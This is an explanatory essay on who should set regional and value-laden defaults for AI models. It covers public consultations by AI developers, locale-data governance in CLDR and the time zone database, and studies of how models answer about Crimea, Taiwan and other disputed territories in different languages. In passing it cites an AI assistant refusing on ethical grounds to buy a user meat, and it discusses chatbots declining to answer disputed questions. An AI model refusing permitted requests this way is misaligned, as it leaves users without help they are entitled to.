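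Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reconstruct the argument for giving the people who will live with a default a say in setting it. Reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so nobody can be certain which values are right, or even whether there is a single right answer. A developer therefore can't justify a contested rule by proving it correct. But the rule may restrict what users can do, as when an AI assistant refuses on ethical grounds to buy someone meat, so the developer needs a political justification instead. Letting everyone affected help make the rule could provide one.

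Supporters sometimes add that large groups make better decisions, but this is harder to defend than the claim that participation is fair. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. Real voters influence one another, so their judgments are not fully independent. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, whereas the case for participation starts from doubt that there is one.

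Steingrüber and Baum point out that a refusal isn't coercion if the user can easily turn to another AI, or buy the meat without one. But switching only helps if the alternatives differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in English, all 21 models they tested leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, so someone who wants a more traditional default could try a dozen chatbots without finding one.

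### What would make a decision legitimate

A decision is legitimate if those bound by it have reason to accept it even when they disagree. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, which means making a model behave as intended. Even if a model behaved well on every test, people could still ask what right a company had to set its rules. Abiri argues that this has already happened with social media. It made publishing far easier, but many people came to question why a handful of firms should control what others see.

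Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe about those who hold power, so it can be measured but also faked. In one study Abiri cites, Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had a legal form. So it also matters whether people have good grounds for their belief.

Good grounds for a regional default would include a chance for the people affected to take part in the decision, especially those who expect to lose by it. Abiri would move important decisions about AI to institutions that people already accept as representing them, such as legislatures, regulators or recognized professional bodies.

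People also need to know what the rule is and why it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A Kenyan who disliked how one of those models talked about marriage couldn't tell whether anyone had chosen that behaviour.

People who object to a rule need somewhere to appeal. Abiri recommends an impartial review with published deadlines, and remedies that can change the rule as well as the individual outcome. The public should also be able to reopen a rule through scheduled reviews or petitions that the rule-makers must answer.

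Most AI development falls well short of this. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, current alignment methods give the public no meaningful part in the process, whereas democratic lawmaking is at least supposed to. Not every default needs such a process. Abiri would reserve public rule-making for systems that meaningfully affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, so a default such as the clock settings for Argentina would not require a citizens' assembly.

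Steingrüber and Baum argue that any democratic procedure contains values, such as the idea that all votes should count equally, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. A community that leaves disputes to its elders, for example, might not accept a ballot in which a 19-year-old's vote counts as much as an elder's. No procedure can avoid this problem entirely. A power to revise helps a little, because people who dislike the procedure can then try to change it.

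### How a model can reflect disagreement

Even a fair process won't make everyone agree. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether a model should then follow average opinion, experts, a democratic consensus, basic rights or whatever protects the most vulnerable. These can conflict. For example, resisting a common prejudice makes a model represent average opinion badly.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralism that developers could aim for. The three are easiest to compare on a single question, such as whether a young person should leave Nepal to work abroad. For *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) collected 2,148 YouTube comments from channels that discuss this subject. The views they catalogued draw on economic need, family duty, anger at the state and love of country.

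| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | How it would answer the question about leaving Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable views | Sets out the case for supporting a family from abroad, the case for staying to build the country, and the regrets of some who left |
| Steerable | Takes the perspective of a chosen group or person | Argues from family duty, if the user or developer has selected that perspective |
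| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population would | Tells 60% of users to go and 40% to stay, if Nepalis are divided 60 to 40 |

Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, seems the best default for a user who hasn't expressed a view. Long chatbot replies often include a few perspectives already, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even a single small model can learn Overton pluralism directly, without the separate community models that an earlier system combined. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer varies by region.

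A single "Nepali view" is hard to find, which complicates steerable pluralism, even though steering a model towards such a view looks like the natural fit for regional versions. Three native speakers independently labelled 300 of the comments by stance, motive, values and emotion. Their agreement averaged 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and fell to 0.42 for comments that took some stance on migration. Nyachhyon and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences of interpretation, because the same comment can sound like anger at the state or despair about it.

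Models are also unreliable at taking on a perspective. Three leading models adopted a single trait, such as a patriotic motive, 59% to 77% of the time, but adopted a full combination of traits only 33% of the time.

Developers can also steer a model towards a culture without asking anyone who belongs to it. In *Whispers of Many Shores*, Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a set of cultural "experts", each a different configuration of a language model, and tested the system with 100 simulated users from 20 countries. They report that cultural alignment scores rose from 0.208 to 0.820, but the score counts how many of the selected experts come from cultures that the system itself marked as relevant. A high score therefore doesn't show that people from those cultures would accept the answers.

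Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results, but when people ask for advice, the answer they get depends on chance. Two sisters in Kathmandu could ask the same question and get opposite answers, and neither would learn that Nepalis disagree about it.

### What happened when developers asked the public

In a 2023 exercise, Anthropic gave participants an unusually direct role in shaping a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans using Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They then trained a model on the resulting constitution. It showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tasks. However, it was a research model, and all the participants were American.

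OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise with less direct influence. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four replies to each, and wrote criteria for a good reply.

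OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

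Researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Despite substantial support from participants, it refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of targeting them on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. The exercise therefore changed the wording of OpenAI's rules for its models, but much less than the participants wanted.

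The exercise also couldn't have set regional defaults. OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the whole group, and outside the United States it averaged about 37 participants per country. It mentions the possibility of several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values, but only as future work.

A newer release, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreements easier to see by publishing the criteria that the same participants wrote and rated for 986 prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the reply to leave out religious commentary, others wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and some wanted it to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

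Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version that keeps only a few highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For Senegal, these criteria call for a neutral tone, cited evidence of economic advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies, but no longer mention the Islamic context. Steingrüber and Baum warn that people may all agree on too few points to regulate a model effectively, and the criterion about analogies suggests they are right. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

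It's also unlikely that anyone from rural Senegal took part, so the criteria probably reflect how outsiders want a chatbot to discuss Senegalese families. Senegal isn't on OpenAI's lists of participants' countries, and its official language is French, so the English requirement would have excluded most people there.

Meta's study, by Zhang and colleagues, was much larger and represented countries far better. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four replies to each. One reply was balanced, two leaned towards opposite values, and the last was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

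In all five countries, most people's preferences were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The models' English answers covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

The study also found a flaw in the usual way developers collect preferences, which is to generate several replies with a model and ask people to pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model for four replies representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. A public consultation can therefore exclude a view by accident if none of the options express it.

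Meta used the improved method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, and released them for others to use in training. The data is valuable for research, but the participants chose between replies and had no power to set rules for Meta's products.

### Who speaks for a region

These results make it hard to justify setting defaults about values by country. If large groups in India have opposite preferences, an "Indian" default would impose one group's preference on the others. Some models already give more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, which will suit many Hindi speakers but not secular ones. A religious Texan may have more in common with a religious Brazilian than with a secular neighbour on how to console someone. Setting defaults by country makes more sense where everyone in the country shares an institution, such as a school curriculum.

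Even when the country is the right unit, someone has to decide who belongs to it. One commenter in the Nepali dataset wrote in English, "I want to go home but I can't". This person presumably lives abroad and knows more than most about the consequences of leaving, but a survey of Nepal's residents would exclude them. A survey open to everyone of Nepali descent would include people whose grandparents emigrated and who will never encounter the default.

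A reasonable rule is to include everyone who will receive the default in the decision. In Dubai, this would give foreign workers a say alongside citizens. It would still exclude the commenter if their phone now places them in another country.

It is easy to exclude minorities unintentionally. Requiring English, as OpenAI did, favours educated people in many countries. PRISM, one of the main datasets of people's preferences about chatbots, has no participants from Nepal, according to Nyachhyon and colleagues. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, write that marginalized language communities have few ways to hold anyone accountable when a model harms them.

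A perfectly representative sample wouldn't solve this problem, because a group that makes up 2% of the population would get 2% of the votes, even on how a model describes that group. Researchers can recruit more of its members to learn what they think, but protecting the group from the majority requires a limit, such as Kazeev and Phan's common floor, on what the majority can decide.

Dissidents may be afraid to answer surveys honestly, so a survey on gay rights in the UAE might measure caution as much as opinion. Abiri's advice to use institutions that people already recognize doesn't help much there, because those institutions belong to the government. A company could consult exiles instead, but it would then be choosing which opposition to listen to.

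AI models used to interpret public opinion may also find opinions where there are none. Nyachhyon and colleagues had three models label the same 300 comments as the native speakers, one at a time, and made them assign a stance to every comment. The models agreed with each other more than the native speakers did, but they had also assigned stances to the 39% of comments in which the speakers found none. High agreement usually counts as a sign of quality, so a developer that checked only for agreement would have missed the problem. Allowing the models to answer that a comment took no stance fixed most of it.

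### Whether consultation is enough

A company can ask thousands of people for their views and then do what it had already planned, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". OpenAI did better than that by publishing its data, changing some of its rules and giving reasons for refusing other changes. In March 2026 it said it was still investing in collective alignment. But OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts and the final wording, and it didn't show participants the rules it had inferred from their answers. A CLDR vetter has more formal power over the abbreviation for September than these participants had over how ChatGPT discusses politics, even though CLDR weights votes by company.

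OpenAI had a good reason to overrule its participants on tailored political content. The participants judged one conversation at a time, so nothing prompted them to consider what might happen if a campaign used the same feature on millions of voters. If the public's preferences had been binding, nobody could have corrected for this. But OpenAI alone decided whether its reason was good enough, and it would have been just as free to overrule people for a bad reason.

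An independent appeal body would help but wouldn't be enough. Meta set up its Oversight Board, a court-like panel, to review decisions about what people may post. Abiri accepts that such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. But they can't justify the company having so much power over public debate.

Abiri proposes "public constitutional AI", in which a public institution adopts the rules for a model, publishes its reasons and revises the rules through public procedures. Developers with users around the world would start from a common set of rules and add local ones, because people in different countries rarely accept one set of rules for the whole world. A representative group of citizens could hear from both sides and propose rules, and the institution would have to adopt them or explain why not.

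This could work in a democracy with a regulator that people trust, but in the UAE the local rules could simply be the monarchy's political line.

OpenAI could take a smaller step without waiting for any legislature. Before it adopts a rule based on a consultation, it could show the draft to the people who took part, publish how many in each country reject it, and answer their objections.

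## What to do where the region itself is contested

About 2.4 million people live in Crimea, and most of them speak Russian. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, but most other countries still regard it as part of Ukraine. Anyone setting regional defaults for Crimea first has to decide whether to treat it as part of Russia or Ukraine.

None of the five views settles that question. Local usage now favours Russia, but usage in an occupied place partly reflects the occupation, and the people who fled no longer count as locals. Official sources conflict because Russia and Ukraine each claim that their law applies in Crimea. A company with one global standard has to take a side for everybody or find wording that avoids taking one. Users can choose what they see themselves, but the dispute is over what other people see. A public consultation would have to decide whether to include current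 residents or all Ukrainians, which is nearly the same dispute.

Software makers have had to ship something anyway. They have found several ways of doing so, some of which work better than others.

### Names that most people can accept

CLDR normally prefers a country's customary name to its official one, as with "Switzerland". To find the customary name, Unicode CLDR's *Country/Region (Territory) Names* suggests checking newspapers and counting search results. "Côte d'Ivoire" once had 117 million hits in English and "Ivory Coast" 99 million, which the guidance treats as roughly a tie. For sensitive places, contributors should also look for names that the largest audience will accept and that are least likely to offend. This brings back something like CLDR's old preference for the "most widely acceptable" data, but only for a short list of places.

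CLDR also stores alternatives, and each software maker picks the one it wants:

| Default name in English | Stored alternative |
|---|---|
| Falkland Islands | Falkland Islands (Islas Malvinas) |
| Palestinian Territories | Palestine |
| Hong Kong SAR China | Hong Kong |
| Myanmar (Burma) | Myanmar |
| Timor-Leste | East Timor |

For the Falklands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims, the default is the name customary in each language. The alternative is to give both names, with the more familiar one first, such as "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)" in Spanish, so that every reader learns there are two. Going by language works here because the two sides mostly speak different languages. It would help much less with Crimea, where a Russian speaker may well be a Ukrainian who wants the peninsula back.

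Storing alternative names lets the Unicode Consortium avoid some decisions, but it still has to choose a default, and many developers will never look for anything else. The labels on the alternatives can also be contentious. "Palestine" is labelled a "short" form, a category for names that are typically more informal, such as "US" for "United States", but most governments recognize a State of Palestine and wouldn't call its name informal. A developer might also use "Palestine" only because the longer name doesn't fit on a phone screen, and get complaints from people who assume the choice was political.

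Sometimes the governments end the dispute. CLDR used to store a variant of the name "Macedonia" that added "FYROM", for "Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", because Greece objected to the plain name. After the country became North Macedonia in 2019, CLDR adopted the new name and retired the variant.

### Codes, headings and an expensive map

Many programs take their list of countries from ISO 3166, the international standard that defines two-letter codes such as FR for France. Its country names come from the United Nations, so Taiwan appears as "Taiwan, Province of China". A shop that copies the list into its order form will annoy most of its Taiwanese customers.

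Mozilla's *Universal Country List* describes a simple workaround in which the menu's heading changes from "Country" to "Country/Region" and the entry reads just "Taiwan". The form no longer implies that every entry is a country, or that any particular entry isn't one, so readers in Taipei and Beijing can each interpret the heading as they like. This works only because a menu doesn't have to include anything else about Taiwan.

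Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008 but isn't a UN member, and ISO has given it no country code. Software still needs a way to store Kosovar addresses, so CLDR and many others use XK, one of the codes ISO leaves free for users to assign. This lets people in Kosovo select where they live without ISO having to recognize Kosovo.

Mistakes about disputed territory can be expensive. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with a time-zone map on which a few pixels of Kashmir were a different shade from the rest of India. India, which claims all of Kashmir, banned the product, and Microsoft recalled about 200,000 copies, as its geopolitical strategist told a conference in 2004. Large software companies now often have specialists check maps, flags, country lists and place names before a release. This works for a map, which stays the same after approval, but no one can read a chatbot's sentences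 about Kashmir in advance. A reviewer would have to approve a rule for writing them and then test samples.

### The clocks of Crimea

The time zone database (tz database) has one of the best public records of how software handles contested places. Computers and phones around the world use it to work out local time. Volunteers discuss changes on a mailing list, and a coordinator, the computer scientist Paul Eggert, decides. The coordinator isn't supposed to make policy. *Procedures for Maintaining the Time Zone Database* (Lear and Eggert, 2012) requires changes to reflect "the consensus on the ground", meaning what an average person in the street would think the time is.

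The tz database identifies each time zone by a continent or ocean and a place, as in Europe/Paris. Its *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* explains that names usually leave out countries so that they remain valid after political changes. When Hong Kong passed from Britain to China, the name Asia/Hong_Kong did not need to change. Under the same guidelines, maintainers should not create a new zone each time a boundary moves during a war.

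Clocks also make it unusually easy to accommodate two populations in one place. In Xinjiang, in western China, many Uyghurs set their clocks two hours behind the official time, which most Han Chinese residents keep. *tzdb timezone descriptions* (Eggert, 2025) lists both "Beijing Time" and "Xinjiang Time" for China, and people can pick the one they use.

Crimea was a harder case for the time zone database, which moved it to Moscow time in 2014 after the clocks there changed. In June 2019, Ryzhenko, the head of Ukraine's State Agency for e-Governance, called this a "gross violation of the rules of international law" in *Timezone in Autonomous Republic of Crimea and spelling of Kyiv* (Ryzhenko, 2019). Ryzhenko cited UN resolutions and asked for Simferopol to be given Ukrainian time and Ukraine's country code, UA.

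A volunteer replied that UN resolutions were irrelevant unless they changed the time people actually kept. This seems right for clocks, because a phone in Simferopol set to Kyiv time would be an hour slow in winter and its owner would miss buses.

The country code had no such practical answer. The older of the database's two location files allows only one country per place. As a compromise, Eggert listed Simferopol in the Russian section of that file but gave it the Ukrainian code. The head of Ukraine's cyberpolice wrote that he couldn't fully support this but respected Eggert's authority to do it, and Eggert said he wasn't happy with the situation either. Another volunteer objected that the code was supposed to show which government sets the local time. Eggert (2019) answered in *Timezone in Autonomous Republic of Crimea and spelling of Kyiv* that this rule had never been documented and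 that the database already contained too much politics.

The newer file allows several countries per zone and lists Simferopol under "RU,UA". Normally the country with the zone's largest city comes first. Applying that rule here would mean deciding which country Simferopol is in, so the file lists the two codes alphabetically and disclaims any position on territorial claims.

Several people suggested getting rid of readable names. One volunteer answered that calling the zone 314159 wouldn't help, since some people would still consider the hours wrong. A contributor to the tz mailing list once proposed giving every zone a permanent, meaningless identifier and letting a separate, non-technical body look after the names. Nobody was keen, because it meant a lot of extra work for an uncertain benefit. But the idea has some merit, since people who are good at tracking clock changes have no special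 skill at deciding what to call a city.

In 2024 someone asked for other occupied regions to get the same treatment as Crimea. The reply on the tz mailing list (2024) cited the wartime guideline and noted that the volunteers couldn't keep track of moving boundaries. It said the "belligerents" could select Moscow, Kyiv or Tbilisi time.

### From Kiev to Kyiv

In the letter, Ryzhenko also asked for the database to change its spelling of Ukraine's capital from "Kiev", which is based on Russian, to "Kyiv", which is based on Ukrainian, and pointed out that the US Board on Geographic Names had just made the same change. That would have been enough for Google, which follows the board. But the tz database uses mainstream English spelling, and English-language newspapers still mostly wrote "Kiev".

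By April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion, English-language writers had largely switched from "Kiev" to "Kyiv". When Leskiv (2022) again requested the new spelling in *Change Request*, a volunteer who had accepted the earlier refusals agreed that it was time, and Eggert made the change within two days. The tz database's *2022b release of tz code and data available* (2022) explained that "Kyiv" had become more common in English. Eggert did not rename the zones named after Uzhhorod and Zaporizhzhia because English writers hadn't settled on a spelling for either.

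Programs that use the old name, Europe/Kiev, still get the same time as those that use Europe/Kyiv, so the change broke nothing, as a message on the mailing list pointed out to an impatient correspondent.

The rule of following English usage has a mixed record. Under it, Ukrainians waited years for the database to adopt their spelling of their capital, until a war led newspapers to change theirs. The rule would also prevent a president from renaming a city in the database by decree.

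Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal. They must first raise it with the coordinator, then seek rough consensus on the mailing list, and finally go to the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. They have to show the steering group that the decision was materially wrong and caused material harm. Ukraine would probably have lost an appeal over Crimea's time zone, because the entry matched the time in use there. It would also have struggled to prove harm from a spelling that few users see. Still, Ukrainian officials knew who had made the decision, could argue with him in public, and could appeal his decision. People who object to how a chatbot describes Crimea have no comparable way to challenge it.

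### Asking models in each side's language

A language model's answers about Crimea depend on its training, not on an entry that a coordinator could correct. Several research groups have tested whether models give each side of the dispute the same answer.

The newest experiment, in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), found a large difference in a model's answers when only the Chinese script changed. It used 22 pairs of opposing statements, most of them about Taiwan and 14 from an earlier study. A program converted the Chinese versions, character by character, from the Traditional characters used in Taiwan into the Simplified characters used in mainland China. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt had to say whether each statement was true. For "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the probability of a "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Similar statements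 about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no gap between the scripts.

The likely cause is a difference between the texts written in each script. Among 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters did. However, Ko didn't trace the model's answers to particular training data, and tested a heavily compressed version of the model.

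The pattern extends beyond the languages of the two sides. Chupilkin matched the models' ratings of statements about the war in Ukraine to countries by official language. Where the public has a better opinion of Russia, the models' answers in the local language leaned less towards Ukraine, with a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries (1 would be a perfect match). Among 41 donors, countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers had given Ukraine more aid relative to their size. So models already give many countries something like their own public's view of the war, though nobody seems to have designed them to. Only some of the statements concerned Crimea, so the results don't show how large the gap is for Crimea alone.

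*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) covers the South China Sea, most of which China claims against several neighbours. In its results for 2026 models, all eleven scored lower in Chinese than in English, which apparently means their Chinese answers were more favourable to China's claims. GPT-5.3 Chat's score fell from 0.96 in English to 0.11 in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 1.27 to 0.05. The average for Seed 2.0 Lite, a Chinese model, also shifted, although 78.9% of its answers were neutral.

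The form of the question can also affect whether a model takes a side. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five models on four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Bllossom, a small Korean model, gave neutral or unusable answers to 12 of 16 open questions. When it had to choose between two countries, it chose one all 16 times, and in every language it gave Korea the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The models are old and there were few questions, but the result is a reason not to rely on one test format, since a model can look balanced in conversation and still take a side when an app needs a one-word answer.

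Much of this research builds on BorderLines, a set of 726 questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) used it to test GPT-4, which is now long out of date. For territories with a clear controlling country, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in its language and 63.2% of the time when asked in a rival's language. They also tried to reduce this bias. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap to 74.6% against 67.7%.

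That looks like progress, but it was uneven:

| Territory | Language of the question | GPT-4's usual answer | Answer as a UN peacekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russian | Russia | Ukraine |
| Crimea | Ukrainian | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Taiwan | Chinese, Simplified | Republic of China | People's Republic of China |
| Taiwan | Chinese, Traditional | Republic of China | Republic of China |
| Golan Heights | Arabic | Israel | Syria |
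| Golan Heights | Hebrew | Israel | Israel |

The instruction to be neutral removed the disagreement over Crimea but created new ones over Taiwan and the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria. A general request for neutrality evidently doesn't specify what neutrality requires in a particular place.

Another approach is to give the model documents from each side. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) pairs the BorderLines questions with Wikipedia passages in several languages, each labelled with the viewpoint it supports. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), GPT-4o had to weigh such passages against one another before answering. It scored 15% and 19.6% higher on two measures of consistency than when it used retrieved documents in the ordinary way. However, both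 measures count matches with the country that controls the territory, so a model that always chose that country would score very well.

### Four answers about Simferopol

These experiments mostly force a model to name one country. A chatbot can normally answer in a sentence or two, so it could use any of the software makers' techniques when someone asks, for example, "Which country is Simferopol in?"

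A neutral description would be "Simferopol is a city in Crimea." Russians and Ukrainians can both accept that, but it doesn't say which country the city belongs to. It is a good choice when the country is irrelevant, as in a weather forecast. Longer answers are harder to keep neutral because they have to describe disputed events. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare topics from Russian and Ukrainian state media with the country labels removed. Russian outlets described the 2014 referendum as 96–97% support for "reunification", while Ukrainian outlets described an "illegitimate annexation". The tz database only needs an identifier, "Europe/Simferopol", but a chatbot explaining what happened in 2014 has to say that Russia annexed Crimea, reunited with it or took control of it. "Took control of" is the mildest, but many Ukrainians would object that it doesn't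 mention Russia's use of soldiers.

Giving both names helps with the Falklands but not with Crimea, which has much the same name in Russian and Ukrainian. The nearest equivalent is to name both countries. "RU,UA" works in a data file, but "Simferopol is in Russia and Ukraine" would confuse anyone who didn't know about the dispute. It would also suggest that the two claims have equal support, although 100 countries voted for a 2014 UN resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity and 11 voted against it.

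A model can give a proper answer by attributing each position to those who hold it: "Simferopol is in Crimea, which most countries recognize as part of Ukraine. Russia has controlled it since 2014 and claims it as its own." People can check every part of this answer, and it can be the same in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The order of the sentences still matters, because readers tend to take the first as the answer and the second as a qualification. CLDR can put each reader's preferred name first without much harm, but a developer should keep these sentences in the same order in every language.

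Attribution also helps with practical questions. Someone who works in Simferopol and asks how much notice their employer must give needs to know that the courts there apply Russian law, and that Ukraine doesn't recognize that law as valid there. Like the tz database, the model can report the rules people live under without endorsing whoever imposed them.

Some tests would mark such answers wrong. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* failed any answer containing phrases such as "inalienable part" of China, and counted evasive replies as soft censorship. Ko, who wrote both studies and sits in Taiwan's parliament, later found that when rules of this kind failed the models closest to Taiwan's position, it was mostly because those models had attributed the claim to Beijing or denied it. A model can't report Beijing's claim without using some of Beijing's words, so training it to pass such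 a test would discourage it from mentioning the dispute.

The last option is to say nothing. Test writers can do this freely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, could drop a question whose answer key listed Loaita Cay under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. But someone who wants to send a parcel to Simferopol still needs an answer. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the matter, they will look elsewhere and may find only one side's account. Saying nothing makes sense for details that nobody asked about, and perhaps where the law forbids an honest answer, provided the user learns that something is missing.

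### Whether prose is worse than a map

Google already shows people in different countries different names and borders. Li and colleagues accept that it can be desirable for a chatbot to adapt its answers to a culture, but not on territorial disputes. The right answer about what colour brides wear can vary by country, but a chatbot that says Crimea belongs to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian contradicts itself.

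That argument also applies to maps, which are worse in one respect. A border looks like a measurement, and people who glance at it for directions absorb it without thinking. A solid line on a map can't include a caveat, whereas GPT-4 added a note about international recognition of Ukraine's claim when it told Russian speakers that Crimea was Russian.

In other respects, prose is worse than a map. A chatbot that treats Crimea as part of Russia can give historical reasons, answer objections and continue for as long as the user likes, whereas a map only shows the border. The chatbot's slant is also harder to detect, because its wording varies between answers anyway and few people ask the same question in two languages. Two people comparing screenshots of a map can see at once that the border is different.

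Giving different answers in different regions is harder to justify for a chatbot than for a map label, because a chatbot has room for an extra sentence explaining the dispute and can therefore tell readers in Moscow and Kyiv the same thing.

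## Whether AI behaviour can be specified as locale data is

Developers could store a sentence such as "Most countries recognize Crimea as part of Ukraine" in a file where people can read, dispute and replace it, as they do with entries in the time zone database. If developers could write down the rest of a model's regional behaviour in the same way, institutions like those that govern locale data could govern it too.

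### Why locale data is easy to govern

CLDR consists of named fields, each holding one piece of data. A field can be very small. Prices normally use the same decimal separator as other numbers, but the Unicode Consortium keeps a separate field for the Cape Verdean escudo in the Portuguese of Cape Verde, where the separator is a dollar sign.

Vetters vote on each field separately, so people who disagree about a territory's name can still agree on how it writes the time. The committee can also change one field without changing the others. According to the Unicode Consortium, it made the apostrophe the thousands separator for Swiss German in October 2025 and did the same for French-speaking Switzerland five months later. The mismatch in between affected only that symbol.

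Most locale files are short because of inheritance: a locale takes any value it doesn't define from a more general locale, its parent. The file for Irish English, for example, contains only a few items, such as the currency. When a program needs a value for American English, it looks in three places:

1. It looks in en-US.
2. If en-US has no value, it looks in the parent, en.
3. If en has none either, it looks in the root, a generic locale that is as neutral as possible about language and territory.

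The parent's label is usually the child's label with the last part cut off, but Australian English is an exception. The Unicode Consortium gives en-AU the parent en-001, whose own parent is en. The 001 is the United Nations code for the world. The extra step matters because en contains American conventions. If the Australian file had no short date format, the program would use the day-first format in en-001 instead of the American one in en.

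The parent locale can also depend on the kind of data. Chinese in Traditional characters inherits most text directly from the root, because taking it from general Chinese would mix two scripts in one menu. It does inherit sorting rules from general Chinese, since nobody sees mixed text when they are applied.

Inherited values can make a locale's data look more complete than it is. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that, until the October 2026 release, values inherited from another language gave Haitian Creole an artificially high coverage level. CLDR has two markers that help with this kind of problem. One records that somebody has checked an inherited value and found it right for the locale. The other blocks inheritance, for instance where a language has no phrase for "two days ago" and shouldn't use its parent locale's.

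### Frozen releases and declared changes

The Unicode Consortium never changes a version of CLDR after publishing it, so even a small correction requires a new version. Its *CLDR Releases/Downloads* lists every release since December 2003. If a date looks wrong, a programmer can therefore find out exactly which data produced it.

Researchers who test AI models need the same certainty. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of three models, identifies each one by its exact version because a name such as "latest" refers to different models over time.

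New versions of CLDR also have to work with old software. The Unicode Consortium says that changes to the structure of the data are always backward-compatible, so older files keep working. When version 48 renamed the unit "permillion" to "part-per-1e6", it kept the old name as an alias. CLDR also keeps the name of an obsolete territory for five years after its code is withdrawn, under the Consortium's *CLDR Data Retention Policy*. The Consortium warns implementers about larger changes. The 2025 release notes announced that the default for numbering weeks would change in version 49, but the notes for version 49 postponed the change to version 50.

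Anyone may alter CLDR data for their own product. But a company that claims to conform to the Unicode Consortium's specification must declare which types of CLDR data it uses, where it overrides them and where it uses a stored alternative, such as the short German name for Hong Kong. The Consortium supplies test files that pair inputs with expected results. A company that has overridden some data may need to edit or skip the affected tests.

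The closest equivalent in AI is OpenAI's promise to flag legally required changes in each response. That promise doesn't cover choices that no law required. A declaration modelled on CLDR's would also list those choices, including which curriculum the Estonian version follows and which edition.

### A behaviour variant for an invented country

Every value in the table below is made up for illustration. Corvenne is an imaginary French-speaking country that shares a lake with its neighbour, Lastria.

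| Field | Value | Source | Who decides | Can the user override it? | What it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Metric | Local usage | Local vetters | Yes | The world default, also metric |
| Assumed jurisdiction | Corvenne, named in the answer | Official statute book | The developer | Yes, by naming another country | Nothing; without a value, the model asks |
| Form of address | "Tu", the informal "you" | Local usage | Local vetters | Yes | Nothing; it replaces "vous" from general French |
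| Emergency numbers | 112, and 1414 for lake rescue | Interior ministry | The government | No | Nothing; inheritance is blocked |
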